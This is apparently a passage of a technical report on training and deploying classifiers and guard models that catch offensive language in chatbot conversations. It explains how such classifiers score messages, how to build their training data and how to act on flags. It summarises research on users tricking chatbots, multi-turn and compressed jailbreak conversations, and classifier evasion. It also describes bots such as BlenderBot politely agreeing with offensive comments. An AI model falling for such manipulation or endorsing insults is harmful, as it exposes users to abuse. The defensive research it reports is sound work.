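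They then trained BERT on different datasets and tested it on these messages. Training on their own data gave an F1 of 88.9, here averaged over abusive and acceptable messages. Wikipedia comments gave 88.4, but that set was about 40 times larger than any of the others. When the researchers cut it to a similar size, the score fell to 83.7. A large enough set of off-topic forum comments can thus work about as well as the researchers' own data, at least when the abuse is mostly direct insults and harassment.

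These classifiers do much worse on requests to a modern chatbot. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 messages from a public demonstration of Vicuna, a chatbot built on a large language model, in March and April 2023. About 7% were toxic. Many users asked politely for something offensive or tried to trick the bot into writing it, rather than insulting anyone directly.

Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on several datasets and tested it on messages from ToxicChat. Its F1 was 28.4 after training on Jigsaw comments, 51.6 after training on *ConvAbuse* messages, and 72.1 after training on other ToxicChat messages. Combining six older datasets gave only 42.7, less than *ConvAbuse* alone, so adding data of the wrong kind can make the model worse. The older datasets most likely did worse because they have few examples of someone asking for an insult,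 which users of general-purpose chatbots often do.

ToxicChat labels only the user's first message in each conversation, not the bot's reply. The researchers first ran most of the messages through Jigsaw's Perspective and labelled those with very low scores as harmless without reading them. This saved about 60% of the labelling and, in a trial, missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. However, any toxic message that Perspective scored very low is mislabelled as harmless in the dataset.

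Privacy is another obstacle to using logs. Lin and colleagues did all the labelling themselves because the messages might contain personal information. Cercas Curry and colleagues could not publish the Alana conversations. Outside researchers therefore often have to work with old logs or data from small demonstrations. A company with a popular chatbot can use its own users' conversations if its privacy rules allow it.

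### Labels written by other models

Guard models cover many kinds of harm, so they need more labels than a small team can write. Developers increasingly get some of these labels from other models. Wulczyn and colleagues did something similar in 2016, when they used their classifier to label all 63 million Wikipedia comments after finding it about as reliable as three crowdworkers combined.

Machine labels are less useful when they come from a model no better than the one being trained. In 2020, Xu and colleagues used their best classifier to label a large number of unlabelled messages, then trained a new classifier on these as well as the human labels. Average F1 over four test sets was 79.9, compared with 81.6 without the extra messages, presumably because the new classifier learned the first one's mistakes.

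A stronger model can add detail to human labels. *GLiGuard* started with a public dataset in which people had already marked prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. It kept those verdicts and used GPT-4.1 to assign each unsafe item to one of 14 categories of harm. This is sensible because if GPT-4.1 puts a threat in the wrong category, the classifier may give the wrong reason for a flag, but it can still learn from the human label that the message is unsafe.

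Alibaba's team used disagreement between models to find borderline cases. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the proportion of safe to unsafe examples in training affects how readily a model labels messages unsafe. The team split its data into two parts, trained models with different proportions on one part, and had them vote on the other. Then it swapped the parts and repeated the process. Where the models disagreed, the team labelled the example "controversial". This is much cheaper than asking 100 people, but the messages models disagree on are not necessarily the ones people disagree on.

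*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared majority votes by language models with majority votes by people on social media posts about US elections. The models agreed well with people on clearly defined categories but less well on satire. This weakness matters because a joke or an insult in a story is the kind of acceptable message that the older datasets lack.

Some developers check a sample of the labels by hand. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two computer science students reviewed 128 items from the training set. One agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. This rules out widespread errors, but a sample of 128 could easily miss a problem that affects 1% of the data. If only coarse jokes are mislabelled, the sample may contain hardly any of them.

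Human labels are more useful if people spend their time on hard cases. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes how IBM had people label a first batch of conversations, trained an early version of its guard model on them, and used that version to pick out the messages that were hardest for it to classify, which people then labelled. The method resembles the 2019 game, except that the model picks the hard messages from existing text. It picks only messages that the model classifies with low confidence, so it can miss mistakes made with high confidence.

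### Messages written by models

Developers can also have a model write the messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on about 1.26 million prompts, which a pipeline generated from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the pipeline also generated harmless versions that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the intent. For example, a request for an insult to send to a classmate might be paired with a request for advice on comforting a classmate who received the same insult.

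Such pairs address the weakness of the 2019 data because the classifier can't label both members of a pair correctly just by reacting to alarming words. The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven test sets and wrongly flagged 4.3% of acceptable prompts. As with other guard models' averages, it is unclear how far these results apply to insults. The training data contains only users' prompts, so a developer would need other examples to check a chatbot's replies.

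Synthetic text tends to be too clean and uniform. A classifier may score very well on it and then struggle with real users, who misspell words, change the subject and use slang. HaloGuard's developers tried to reduce this problem by imitating the style of real messages.

In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models play invented Reddit users, each with a biography, interests and a trolling strategy, and write comments for real discussions. They found that this produced more varied text than simply asking for harmful comments. Four existing classifiers caught an average of only 13.5% of the resulting trolling, compared with 24% and 29% in two human-written sets.

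Some of the misses may not have been errors. One example of trolling the researchers gave the models was a joke about a video game with cartels and terrorists, which many chatbot rules would allow. Lee and colleagues built the comments to test classifiers and did not show that training on them helps. Still, the method could produce what the older sets lack. Developers could ask for acceptable messages from characters who are rude, angry or in a sword fight, and have people check the labels.

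### How many examples a developer needs

Large language models have reduced the number of labelled examples needed to teach a classifier a new rule. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) adapted a 62-billion-parameter Google model using 80 labelled messages. It had an F1 of 77 on the adversarial messages from 2019, compared with 67 for the BERT classifier trained on 24,000 messages. With 2,000 labelled messages, the Google model's F1 rose to 91.

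The large model did much worse on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, where its F1 was only 70 with 2,000 examples and the last four messages of each conversation as input. Xu's classifier had reached 80.8 with about a hundredth as many parameters, after training on the full training set of roughly 69,000 messages. The safe examples are a likely reason for the difficulty. They come from the same hostile conversations as the offensive ones, whereas the safe examples in the 2019 data are polite small talk. The need to read several messages does not fully explain the lower score, since the large model scored 81 on the 2019 messages that were offensive only in context.

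A small team can train a classifier for its own rule, but it should choose its examples carefully. Mozes and colleagues warn that a set written by one person may carry that person's biases, though a small set is also easier to review and correct. If the team can collect only 80 examples, it would help to include swearing between friends, angry complaints and threats by fictional villains in many of the examples labelled safe, as long as its rule allows them.

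## Choosing the model and how much of the conversation it reads

Once developers have labelled examples, they choose a model to train and decide how much of the conversation it reads along with each message. The two choices depend on each other because some models make good use of earlier turns, while others get worse when given more text.

### How an encoder scores a message

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers, without writing anything. The BERT model that Dinan and colleagues trained in 2019 is an encoder with 12 layers. It scores a message in five steps:

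1. A program splits the message into tokens and puts a special marker in front of them.
2. The model looks up a vector (here a list of 768 numbers) for the marker and for each token.
3. Each layer updates every vector using all the others. The vector for "worthless" therefore ends up different in "people like that are worthless" and "this ticket is worthless".
4. A final layer takes the marker's vector, which by now draws on the whole message, and computes two numbers from it, one for "acceptable" and one for "offensive".
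5. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "offensive" is the score.

For example, if the two numbers are −0.7 for "acceptable" and 0.9 for "offensive", the calculation is:

score = e^0.9 ÷ (e^0.9 + e^−0.7) = 2.46 ÷ (2.46 + 0.50) = 0.83

Training adjusts the weights in all the layers so that offensive examples score high and acceptable ones low. Dinan and colleagues then adjusted a constant in the final layer to get the best F1 on a separate set of messages. Changing this constant has the same effect as moving the threshold.

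A classifier that only labels messages safe or unsafe doesn't identify the kind of harm. *GLiGuard* describes an encoder that processes the message together with the names of the possible labels, each with its own marker. A small final network then scores each label from the vector at its marker. A single pass can therefore show whether a message is unsafe and what kind of harm it contains.

*GLiGuard* also describes a rule that marks a reply as safe if it refuses a request. This rule would mark an insulting refusal such as "No, you pathetic idiot" as safe, so developers who want to catch offensive language should leave it out.

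### How a guard model scores a message

Most guard models are decoders, which write text one token at a time. At each step, a decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Llama Guard's score is one of these probabilities, so developers can set a threshold on it as they would with an encoder's score.

One model can check both sides of a conversation because the instruction specifies whose messages to assess. Suppose a person writes, "You're a worthless machine," and the bot answers, "I'm sorry you feel that way." If the policy forbids insults, the guard should output "unsafe" for this exchange when the instruction names the user and "safe" when it names the bot.

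Some systems use the model's written verdict instead of the probability. *SalamahBench* describes using a program to extract the label and category from the generative version of Qwen3Guard's output by matching patterns. For replies, the model also writes whether the bot refused. If the model writes something unexpected, the program may find no verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard* describes software that treats such a message as having failed the check. This is cautious, but it adds some false positives unrelated to the message.

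Guard models can also be sensitive to the format of their input. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested public guard models on formats that differed from their training data. Each model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format. A threshold that works well on one format may therefore work poorly on another.

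Pham and colleagues then took 1,000 cases, rewrote each in several formats, and trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on them. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar formats. These tests used written policies and logs of AI agents, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary chat. Still, developers should give a guard model the conversation in the format it was trained on, or retrain it on the format they use.

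### What the earlier turns add

A classifier that reads only the answer must give "Yes, you should definitely do it!" the same score whether the question was "Should I apply for the job?" or "Should I hurt myself?" A well-trained classifier will give it a low score, because most people who write this sentence mean it kindly. Lowering the threshold enough to flag the harmful use would also flag the kind ones.

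In 2019, Dinan and colleagues measured how much the earlier turns help. They used the messages that crowdworkers had written as offensive continuations of a conversation, and trained each model with and without the preceding turns. One of the models, fastText, averages the vectors of all the words and scores the average. The table gives the mean F1 over five training runs:

| Model | Message only | Message and context |
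|---|---|---|
| fastText (averaged word vectors) | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT, context and message run together | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, context marked off from message | 59.0 | 66.4 |

BERT improved because its layers can connect words in different turns. For example, the vector for "it" in "you should definitely do it" can include information from "hurt myself" in the question.

Marking the earlier turns as separate from the message to be judged helped further. The researchers added one learned vector to every token in the earlier turns and a different one to every token in the message. Without these markers, BERT has to infer where the message begins and may attribute one speaker's insult to the other. BERT's original training had already used such markers to separate two passages when predicting whether the second followed the first.

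Marking raised the score by 5.9 points (60.5 to 66.4), more than the 3.7 points gained by adding unmarked context. These differences are somewhat uncertain. The two BERT models that read only the message are almost identical but scored 2.2 points apart, which gives an idea of how much results vary between training runs.

FastText got worse with context because it averages the tokens it reads, so earlier conversation dilutes the message. The offensive messages were about eight tokens long on average, so for a message on its own, each token contributes about an eighth of the result. With 40 tokens of earlier conversation, each contributes only about 1/48. Those 40 tokens came from the same friendly small talk whether or not the final message was offensive, so they gave the model almost no information about it. Averaging also ignores word order and who said what.

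The improvement for BERT probably overstates the value of context in ordinary use, because workers wrote these messages to get past a classifier that read one message at a time. On the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test set, context raised F1 by only 2.5 points.

### How many turns to include

A classifier that reads one turn takes little compute and can catch slurs and plain insults. Adding the message that a reply answers lets it also catch the advice about self-harm. Some cases need more of the conversation. If a person mentions having a stutter and the bot writes "T-t-take your time" four turns later, the classifier needs the earlier message to recognise the mockery.

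Many developers therefore include the last few turns, up to a fixed number of tokens. A limit of 512 tokens holds dozens of short chat messages, but perhaps only one long reply from a modern assistant. If the conversation is too long, the program should cut the oldest turns first and keep all of the message being classified.

Large guard models can often read the whole conversation. vLLM's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* guide gives a limit of 32,768 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version, which runs on a single graphics processor. The main problem is the computation needed to reread the conversation for each check. Suppose each message and its reply together have 200 tokens, and the guard rereads everything after each exchange. It processes a total of 11,000 tokens over 10 exchanges and 42,000 over 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples the work. A decoder can avoid much of this work by storing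 its earlier calculations, but an ordinary encoder can't because each new token changes the vectors of all the earlier ones.

### Compressing a long conversation

In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) tried to reduce computation by keeping only the human's messages and combining them into a single list. The method comes from attackers, who found they could condense a long manipulative conversation into one message and still get a harmful answer. Kim trained three guard models on 779 conversations, either in full or in one of three compressed layouts: a list with dashes, a numbered list, or a layout resembling Python code.

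The test was SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 conversations designed to trick chatbots, of which 298 involve hate or harassment. Compression cut the average input for Qwen3Guard from 3,231 tokens to 173 with dashes. The table gives recall, averaged over three training runs:

| Guard model | Full conversation | Dashes | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
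| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Qwen3Guard's rise from 54.9% to 93.8%, which Kim emphasises, is hard to trust. Replacing the dashes with numbers lowered recall to 33.6%, although the messages were the same. The full-conversation version also scored exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, which is odd for models trained separately.

More importantly, high recall means little without a false positive rate, and Kim gives none for this test. The paper's false positive rates of 1% to 2% are for Llama Guard on a different test with only 93 harmless conversations, so they don't show whether Qwen3Guard with dashes can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

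The reduction in training tokens is also smaller for a company that has its own conversation logs. Kim reports a 93-fold reduction, from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000, but almost half of the 15.7 million are used to generate the bot's replies, which such a company already has. Without those tokens, the reduction is still about 50-fold.

For an offensive-language classifier, the method's biggest drawback is that it discards everything the bot says. It therefore can't check the bot's replies, and it can make the human's messages harder to judge. For example, "You're disgusting" reads differently if the bot has just written something racist. Compression may suit checking the human's messages in very long conversations, if developers measure false positives for their own model and layout.

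### Keeping a running score

A classifier can also keep a summary of the conversation and update it after each exchange. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, designed one for conversations that become harmful gradually, though no single message looks bad. It tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening, how much the bot has revealed about particular people or organisations, and whether the bot has begun to refuse less often. A network with about 52,000 parameters combines these signals with a few others, such as the length of the reply, into a score that changes with each exchange.

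The researchers generated 1,200 conversations from templates, each with eight user messages. Half were harmful, and the rest were harmless conversations on matching topics. The system ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates, the figure fell to 82.9%, so the system had partly learned the original wording. A second version, trained to ignore the type of attack, scored 91.9% on both sets.

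Neither version performed well on new kinds of attack. Using a larger set with five kinds, the researchers trained each version on four and tested it on the fifth. The average score was 62.8% for the first version and 64.7% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Both did worse than guessing on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

Mishra and colleagues also tested the system on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary conversations, all with three user messages. The second version scored 92.9%. Among the guard models that read the full transcript, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 99.7% and a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 69.5%, so giving a model the whole conversation doesn't guarantee a high score.

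To be usable, the system needs the right threshold as well as a good ranking. With a threshold chosen on the generated conversations, the first version caught only 20.7% of the attacks written by people and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary conversations. The paper is inconsistent about the second version's false-positive rate with a threshold set on the original templates. The text gives 0% on about 1,000 ordinary chats, but a table gives 60%.

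The running score was not especially fast either. Computing the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in conversations with eight user messages, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read a complete eight-message transcript. In conversations with 128 user messages, the signals took 1,743 milliseconds per turn because the program reprocessed the whole conversation each time. A better program could avoid this by reusing its earlier results.

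The attacks in this study are mostly attempts to extract harmful instructions or private information. Offensive language can also build up when someone makes a long series of mild digs that each score below the threshold. To detect this, developers could start with a simpler method, such as averaging the scores of the last ten messages, and check whether it catches anything the ordinary classifier misses.

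### Whether the guard should reason first

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which is slow because the model has to run once for each token it writes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether the reasoning makes the verdict more accurate.

Earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning often used models that also differed in size and training data. Na trained two versions of the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and a written explanation, using the same training schedule. One version learned to write the explanation and then the verdict, while the other learned to write only the verdict. Over three training runs each, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it.

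Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that classifies text in one pass. Its F1 averaged 82.90 across harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, compared with 82.05 for a published reasoning guard with 1 billion parameters trained on the same examples. None of the three scores measures insults separately. Because the difference is small and the encoder was pretrained more recently, Na claims only that a small encoder can be good enough.

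LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation that the reasoning guard does. This is an estimate based on the fact that the reasoning guard has about three times as many parameters and generates on the order of a hundred tokens before its verdict.

The reasoning seems to have contributed little because the model's verdict was usually set beforehand. When Na had the model write new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state also measured about the same confidence in "harmful" early in the reasoning as at the end.

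Reasoning also made it harder to choose a strict threshold. When Na set each model's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of acceptable inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they barely separated likely cases from very likely ones. Even LeanGuard missed more than half of the harmful inputs at this setting, so a developer who can tolerate very few false positives has to accept many missed detections with either model.

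Na warns that the tests may be too easy to show the benefit of reasoning. LeanGuard, reading only 512 tokens, did about as well as the published reasoning guard because most of the test texts are short or have the important part near the beginning. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that require several steps. The *SafePyramid* results fit this, since gpt-oss-safeguard did much better on rules with exceptions when researchers asked about one rule at a time. For a short rule against insults and threats, it makes sense to start with a model that gives only a label. Written reasoning may still help people who review disputed flags, and developers can generate it for those messages alone.

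### How large the model needs to be

Training on the right examples can matter more than the model's size. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine datasets into one with 32,460 examples and a common set of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled every example, and people settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed.

Further training on part of the new dataset raised the F1 on unsafe content from 68.8 to 89.8 for the Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 80.2 to 91.3 for the one with 8 billion. After this training, the small model did better than the large one had before it, and was within 1.5 points of the large one's new score.

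But these gains did not carry over to messages from other sources. On two datasets that Mo and colleagues had left out of training, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of only 36.9. Part of the drop may be because toxic messages are rare in one of the two, ToxicChat, which tends to lower precision. Even so, using the larger model did not prevent the drop, and a trained Llama Guard 3 of the same size scored 66.1 on the same messages.

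*GLiGuard* reports a similar result for an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. The model had an average F1 of 87.7 on five tests of users' prompts. The best guard model in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, scored 89.4, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 82.5. GLiGuard processed up to 16 times as many messages in a given time as the larger models, with up to 17 times less delay. Fastino Labs built GLiGuard and ran the comparison, so other developers should repeat it on their own messages. For a chatbot that checks every message and every reply, this speed difference can justify losing a point or two of F1.

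### Judging a reply while the bot writes it

Most chatbots show a reply as they write it, so a classifier that runs only once the text is complete must either delay the whole reply or let the person read it unchecked. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by classifying the reply token by token.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the person's message goes to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. One part of the guard labels the whole message, and the surrounding software decides whether to continue. If the software continues, the guard receives each token of the reply as soon as the chatbot produces it. A second part of the guard then labels the reply so far, and the software can stop the reply at any point. The guard reads from left to right, so it can reuse its computation for the earlier tokens.

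A streaming guard, which checks a reply as the bot writes it, may judge a sentence before it is complete. If the bot writes, "'You're worthless' is a cruel thing to say, and he should apologise," a guard that has read only the first two words may flag an insult that the bot is about to condemn. Later words can't undo the flag if the software has already stopped the reply. Tests of streaming guards reflect this. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts a reply as unsafe if the guard flags it at any point.

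A long reply also gives the guard more chances to make a mistake. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of a false flag, a harmless reply of 200 tokens would have a 2% chance of being stopped. In practice, verdicts on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the actual figure would differ.

A streaming guard can also act too late. If a reply is polite until its last sentence, the person has already read most of it when the guard stops it. Developers can hold back a sentence at a time, which gives the guard more to read but adds a short delay. They can measure how much accuracy is lost by judging early if they run the same labelled replies through the streaming guard and through one that reads complete replies. For a companion bot that writes one or two sentences at a time, waiting for the complete reply is probably simpler.

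### Matching the design to the chatbot

These designs can be combined. For example, a small encoder might check every message, while a larger guard model reads the full conversation only when the encoder's score is close to the threshold.

| Design | Main costs | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, one message | Very little computation; misses offences that depend on context | Catching slurs and plain insults in heavy traffic or on a phone |
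| Small encoder, last few turns marked off | Slightly more computation; needs training examples with context | Checking both sides of everyday conversation under a stable rule |
| Guard model, whole conversation | More computation, especially in long conversations; sensitive to input format | Rules that change often, or offences that depend on much earlier turns |
| Guard model that reasons first | Roughly 100 times the computation of a small encoder | Complicated policies and human review of disputed flags |
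| Compressed list of the human's messages | About 5% of the tokens, but no bot replies; results vary greatly with model and layout | An experimental check on the human's side of very long conversations |
| Running score | Needs labelled whole conversations; poor at new kinds of attack | An extra check for harm that builds up gradually |
| Streaming guard | Must judge unfinished sentences; the person may see part of an offensive reply | Long replies that people read as the bot writes them |

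## Acting on flags in the human's messages and the chatbot's replies

Whichever model does the classifying, the system needs a procedure for what to do with a flag. Xu and colleagues set out the usual two-stage version in 2020:

1. The person sends a message, and the classifier scores it.
2. If the score is above the threshold, the system goes straight to step 5 without using a reply from the bot.
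3. If the message passes, the bot drafts a reply and the classifier scores the draft.
4. If the draft passes, the system sends it and adds it to the conversation history.
5. If the classifier flags either the message or the draft, the system sends a prepared safe reply.
6. The safe reply enters the history as if the bot had written it, and the conversation continues as normal.

Step 6 lets the bot follow the conversation from there. If the system offers to talk about Gary Numan and the person asks, "Who's that?", the bot can answer only if its history includes the offer. The rejected draft should stay out of the history because these bots often copied earlier text.

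Developers also have to decide whether to keep the person's flagged message in the conversation history. Keeping it helps the bot interpret a follow-up such as "Sorry, I was only joking." But the bot may copy the offensive language, and a classifier that reads earlier turns may flag the person's next message because of the earlier one, even if the new message is harmless.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of prepared reply. One was an apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the person for talking. The other was a non sequitur, which asked whether the person wanted to talk about something else and suggested a topic chosen at random from 1,087 safe ones. In one test, after a person wrote that old people are gross, the chatbot offered to discuss Gary Numan.

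### How the two sides differ

The system can discard a flagged draft of the chatbot's reply because nobody has seen it. If the flag was wrong, the person loses one good answer and may notice an odd change of subject. A flag on the person's own message is harder to handle, because the person knows what they wrote and will take the chatbot's reply as a reaction to it.

People also have many reasons to use offensive words. A classifier might flag all four of these messages:

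- "You useless piece of junk." The person is insulting the bot.
- "Go on, tell me which race is the stupidest." The person is trying to provoke an offensive reply.
- "My boss called me a fat cow in front of everyone. What should I do?" The person is quoting an insult to get advice.
- "I'm a worthless piece of shit and nobody would miss me." The person is in distress and may be at risk of suicide.

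An offer to talk about Gary Numan would be a reasonable reply to the first two messages, but it would hurt the sender of the third and could endanger the sender of the fourth, who may conclude that asking for help is pointless. Xu and colleagues did not study replies to people who mention harming themselves. A safer design would check for signs of self-harm first and let that result override a flag for offensive language. For quoted insults, the system could pass the message to the bot and rely on checking the bot's reply.

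Checking the person's messages is still useful. In the conversations where crowdworkers provoked bots, the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but only 12.9% of acceptable ones. However, a system that blocks every flagged message also loses the acceptable replies, which made up about two thirds of the replies to offensive messages. A gentler option is to let the bot draft a reply to a flagged message but use a lower threshold for flagging that reply.

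### How often people abuse chatbots

How a chatbot handles flagged messages from humans matters more if abuse is common. Xu and colleagues say that one in ten conversations contains abuse and cite two older studies, but those studies measured something else.

De Angeli and Carpenter, in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, examined logs from 22 November 2004 for Jabberwacky, a chatbot that people talked to for fun. They selected 146 conversations, including every one in which the user wrote more than 20 messages, and dropped ten that were not mainly in English. They listed 147 common word stems (words without their endings) from the users' messages and found that about 10% of these stems were insulting or offensive.

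The paper found that 14 conversations, or 11% by its count, were mainly about hard-core sex, usually with harsh abuse. This is the closest it comes to giving a share of conversations, and even this figure may not represent Jabberwacky's users, because the sample favoured long conversations. *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) reports the same two percentages for the same bot. The two papers probably describe the same logs, so the later one adds little evidence.

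Xu and colleagues also cite *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor* (Lortie and Guitton, 2011) as showing that people are more aggressive when they believe they are talking to a bot. Lortie and Guitton analysed 57 conversations between judges and human participants in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chat with people and programs and try to tell them apart. The judges mistook the person for a machine in 16 of the conversations. Aggressiveness on its own did not differ significantly between the two groups. The only significant difference was in the judges' overall pattern across five behaviours, which included compliments and talk about themselves. The judges may also have become hostile first and afterwards taken their partner's dullness as a sign of a machine.

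Later work better supports a figure of around a tenth. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, found offensive language in more than 10% of conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices. Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, say that about 10% of users are aggressive towards such systems. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cites an estimate that 5% to 30% of users' messages are abusive. These are shares of conversations, users and messages respectively, so they are not directly comparable.

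Some of this abuse is a response to the bot's mistakes. Brendel and colleagues give the example of users who swear when the system makes an error. In their first experiment, with 175 people and bots that made no errors, they saw no increase in aggression. A false positive that makes the bot change the subject may therefore provoke swearing, which the classifier then flags.

### Polite replies that agree with something offensive

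The yea-sayer effect, in which a bot goes along with something offensive, can occur even when the reply contains no offensive words. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person said they went to the park to see whether they could take people's things. BlenderBot, the chatbot the researchers were trying to make safer, answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun."

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They took 2,000 threads from Reddit, half of them chosen because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. Two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, added a reply to each thread. Five crowdworkers then marked each message as offensive or safe, and as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards each earlier message. A label of "offensive" or "agree" counted if at least two of the five chose it.

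Reddit users agreed with offensive comments 41.62% of the time and with safe ones 12.89% of the time. Baheti and colleagues suggest that most people don't answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Training data drawn from these threads includes the agreement but not the reactions of people who kept quiet. DialoGPT and GPT-3 both produced agreeing replies almost twice as often for offensive comments as for safe ones.

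Replies that agree with an offensive comment are usually offensive themselves. The crowdworkers marked 90.7% of such Reddit replies as offensive. A list of banned words would rarely catch offensive replies from a model like DialoGPT, because only 3.35% of them contained profanity.

Baheti and colleagues then had people judge several bots' replies to 250 offensive threads. BlenderBot gave the fewest offensive replies (13.6%) but agreed with the offensive comment most often (26.0%), so a developer who counted only offensive replies would have picked the bot that agreed most. Many of BlenderBot's replies were warm and began with phrases like "I know right?" DialoGPT was offensive in 26.0% of its replies and agreed in 21.2%. Further training on safe, neutral replies reduced DialoGPT's figures to 18.4% and 17.2%.

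Giving the classifier the person's message won't be enough to catch replies that agree with an insult unless its training data or policy also treats agreement as a violation. In 2021, the best classifier had an F1 of only 0.46 for detecting whether a reply agreed with the message before it, and crowdworkers often disagreed about which replies agreed. Current guard models may well do better, but developers should test agreement detection separately. If the guard reads a written policy, they can add a rule such as "Flag replies that agree with or praise an insult."

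### What to send instead

A prepared reply is only one of the possible responses to a flag:

| Response | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Canned apology | A flagged draft, when there is no time to write another | Dull, and confusing if the flag was wrong |
| Non sequitur | Casual abuse of a bot meant for small talk | Callous if the person is upset; may seem to accept the abuse |
| Fresh reply | A flagged draft in answer to a reasonable message | Slower, with more chances for an offensive draft to get through |
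| Counter-argument | A prejudiced claim about a group | Needs a capable bot; may start a quarrel |
| Warning | Repeated insults | Unfair if the flag was wrong |
| Ending the chat | Abuse that continues after a warning | Cuts off people who still need help |

Generating a new reply is often the most useful response to a flagged draft, but it lets more offensive replies reach the person than sending a prepared one. Suppose a provocation makes 40 out of 100 drafts offensive, and the classifier catches 36 of them without flagging any acceptable ones. If the system replaces each flagged draft with a prepared apology, 4% of the final replies are offensive. If it instead keeps drafting until a reply passes, about 6% are offensive, because 64 of every 100 drafts pass and 4 of those are offensive. A sensible limit is one or two new drafts, followed by a prepared reply.

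Blocking words while the bot writes is less effective. Xu and colleagues tried this with two word lists. A classifier flagged 9.1% of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit conversations with the first list blocked and 7.9% with the second, compared with 10.0% without blocking. The bot could still produce offensive replies using words that weren't on the list.

### Which responses reduce further abuse

The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested eight responses on real users between May and August 2020. Their chatbot was an entry in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. When a user said something offensive, the bot chose one type of response and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers collected 13,276 conversations containing offensive language and counted how often the user offended again:

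| Response | Example | Offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why | "Why did you say that?" | 95.2% |
| Ask why, using the user's name | "Why did you say that, Peter?" | 94.7% |
| Decline, using the user's name | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter." | 93.8% |
| Decline | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 91.8% |
| Object, then suggest a topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then a question about music | 47.1% |
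| Decline, then suggest a topic | "I'd rather not talk about that", then the question | 46.6% |
| Sympathise, then suggest a topic | "Sorry to disappoint", then the question | 43.2% |
| Decline using the name, then suggest a topic | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter", then the question | 40.6% |

Suggesting a new topic roughly halved repeat offences, while the wording before the suggestion mattered much less. A user who ends the conversation counts as not having offended again, but this can't explain the result, because users who stopped offending after a new topic kept talking for another 12 to 16 turns on average.

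The paper's abstract gives 43% as the best result, although the figure for the version with the user's name was slightly lower. Only users who had volunteered a name could hear that version, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. But they offended again 93.8% of the time when the bot used their name without suggesting a topic, so being more cooperative doesn't by itself explain the lower figure.

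These results are for blunt, common abuse. The bot used its responses to abuse only when a message was one of 500 common offensive phrases or a sentence ending in one. This rule caught 64.4% of openly offensive messages in a sample. More than half of the offensive messages were sexual. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that the 500 most common offensive messages made up 53% of all offensive messages collected in an experiment with the same types of response. A short list can catch much of the abuse of a voice assistant, but the study provides little evidence about original insults or arguments about race, and it didn't test warnings or ending the chat.

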